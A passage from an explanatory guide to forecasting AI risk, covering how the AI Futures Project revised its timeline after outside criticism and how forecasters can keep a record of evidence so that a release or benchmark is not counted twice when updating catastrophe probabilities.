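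The AI Futures Project did accept other criticisms, and paid $500 each to Johnson and the pseudonymous critic titotal. Correcting the problems they raised and a few the team found moved Lifland's median in this version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of such a programmer by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. One coding mistake alone shifted the median by nine months, so the change does not measure double counting. But it does show how far a timeline can move when people check a model closely, and any risk estimate based on the original dates would have needed to change too.

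### Keeping a record

Most of these failures are easier to prevent if the forecaster writes down where each number came from. The record can be a spreadsheet or a page of notes.

| What to record | When | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of each AGI date and the conditional risk for it | Before the release | Starting numbers that already include the release |
| One entry for each event, listing all the names it goes by | When the news arrives | One result entered under two names |
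| The date of each expert forecast and the evidence the expert used | When reading the forecast | An expert's reaction entered as fresh data |
| Any two entries that may share a cause | Before calculating | A missing arrow |
| Any correction to the old probabilities, with the reason | After calculating | A correction mistaken for an effect of the release |

The forecaster should begin each calculation from the starting probabilities and apply every entry once, instead of adjusting the latest estimate. This makes old evidence hard to reuse and easy to remove. Suppose the record score in the earlier example came from a faulty test. Deleting that entry and recalculating lowers the risk from 23.4% to 22.9%, if the judgement about the expert stays the same. A forecaster who had kept only the latest estimate would have to guess how much to subtract.

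If the release is already out, the forecaster can use an older forecast of their own, or conditional risks that someone else published before the release. Remembering what they believed a month ago is less reliable, since the release may have changed how they remember it. They should label any remembered number as a reconstruction and try the calculation with a higher and a lower value.

When two entries may overlap, the forecaster can calculate the risk twice, first treating them as independent and then as copies. For the release and its benchmark score, this gives 25.9% and 21.25%. The forecaster needs an arrow between the entries only if the difference matters, and then has to estimate how likely the score was once the model existed, as in the calculation that gave 21.8%.

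Corrections need their own entry because they also change the estimate from before the release. If the forecaster decides that the 30% risk of catastrophe if AGI comes soon should have been 40%, the earlier estimate becomes 19% instead of 16%, and the later one becomes 26.9%. The release accounts for only the increase of about eight points from 19% to 26.9%. If the record lists the correction and the release separately, a reader can apply the tests for published reasoning without guessing what the forecaster believed beforehand.
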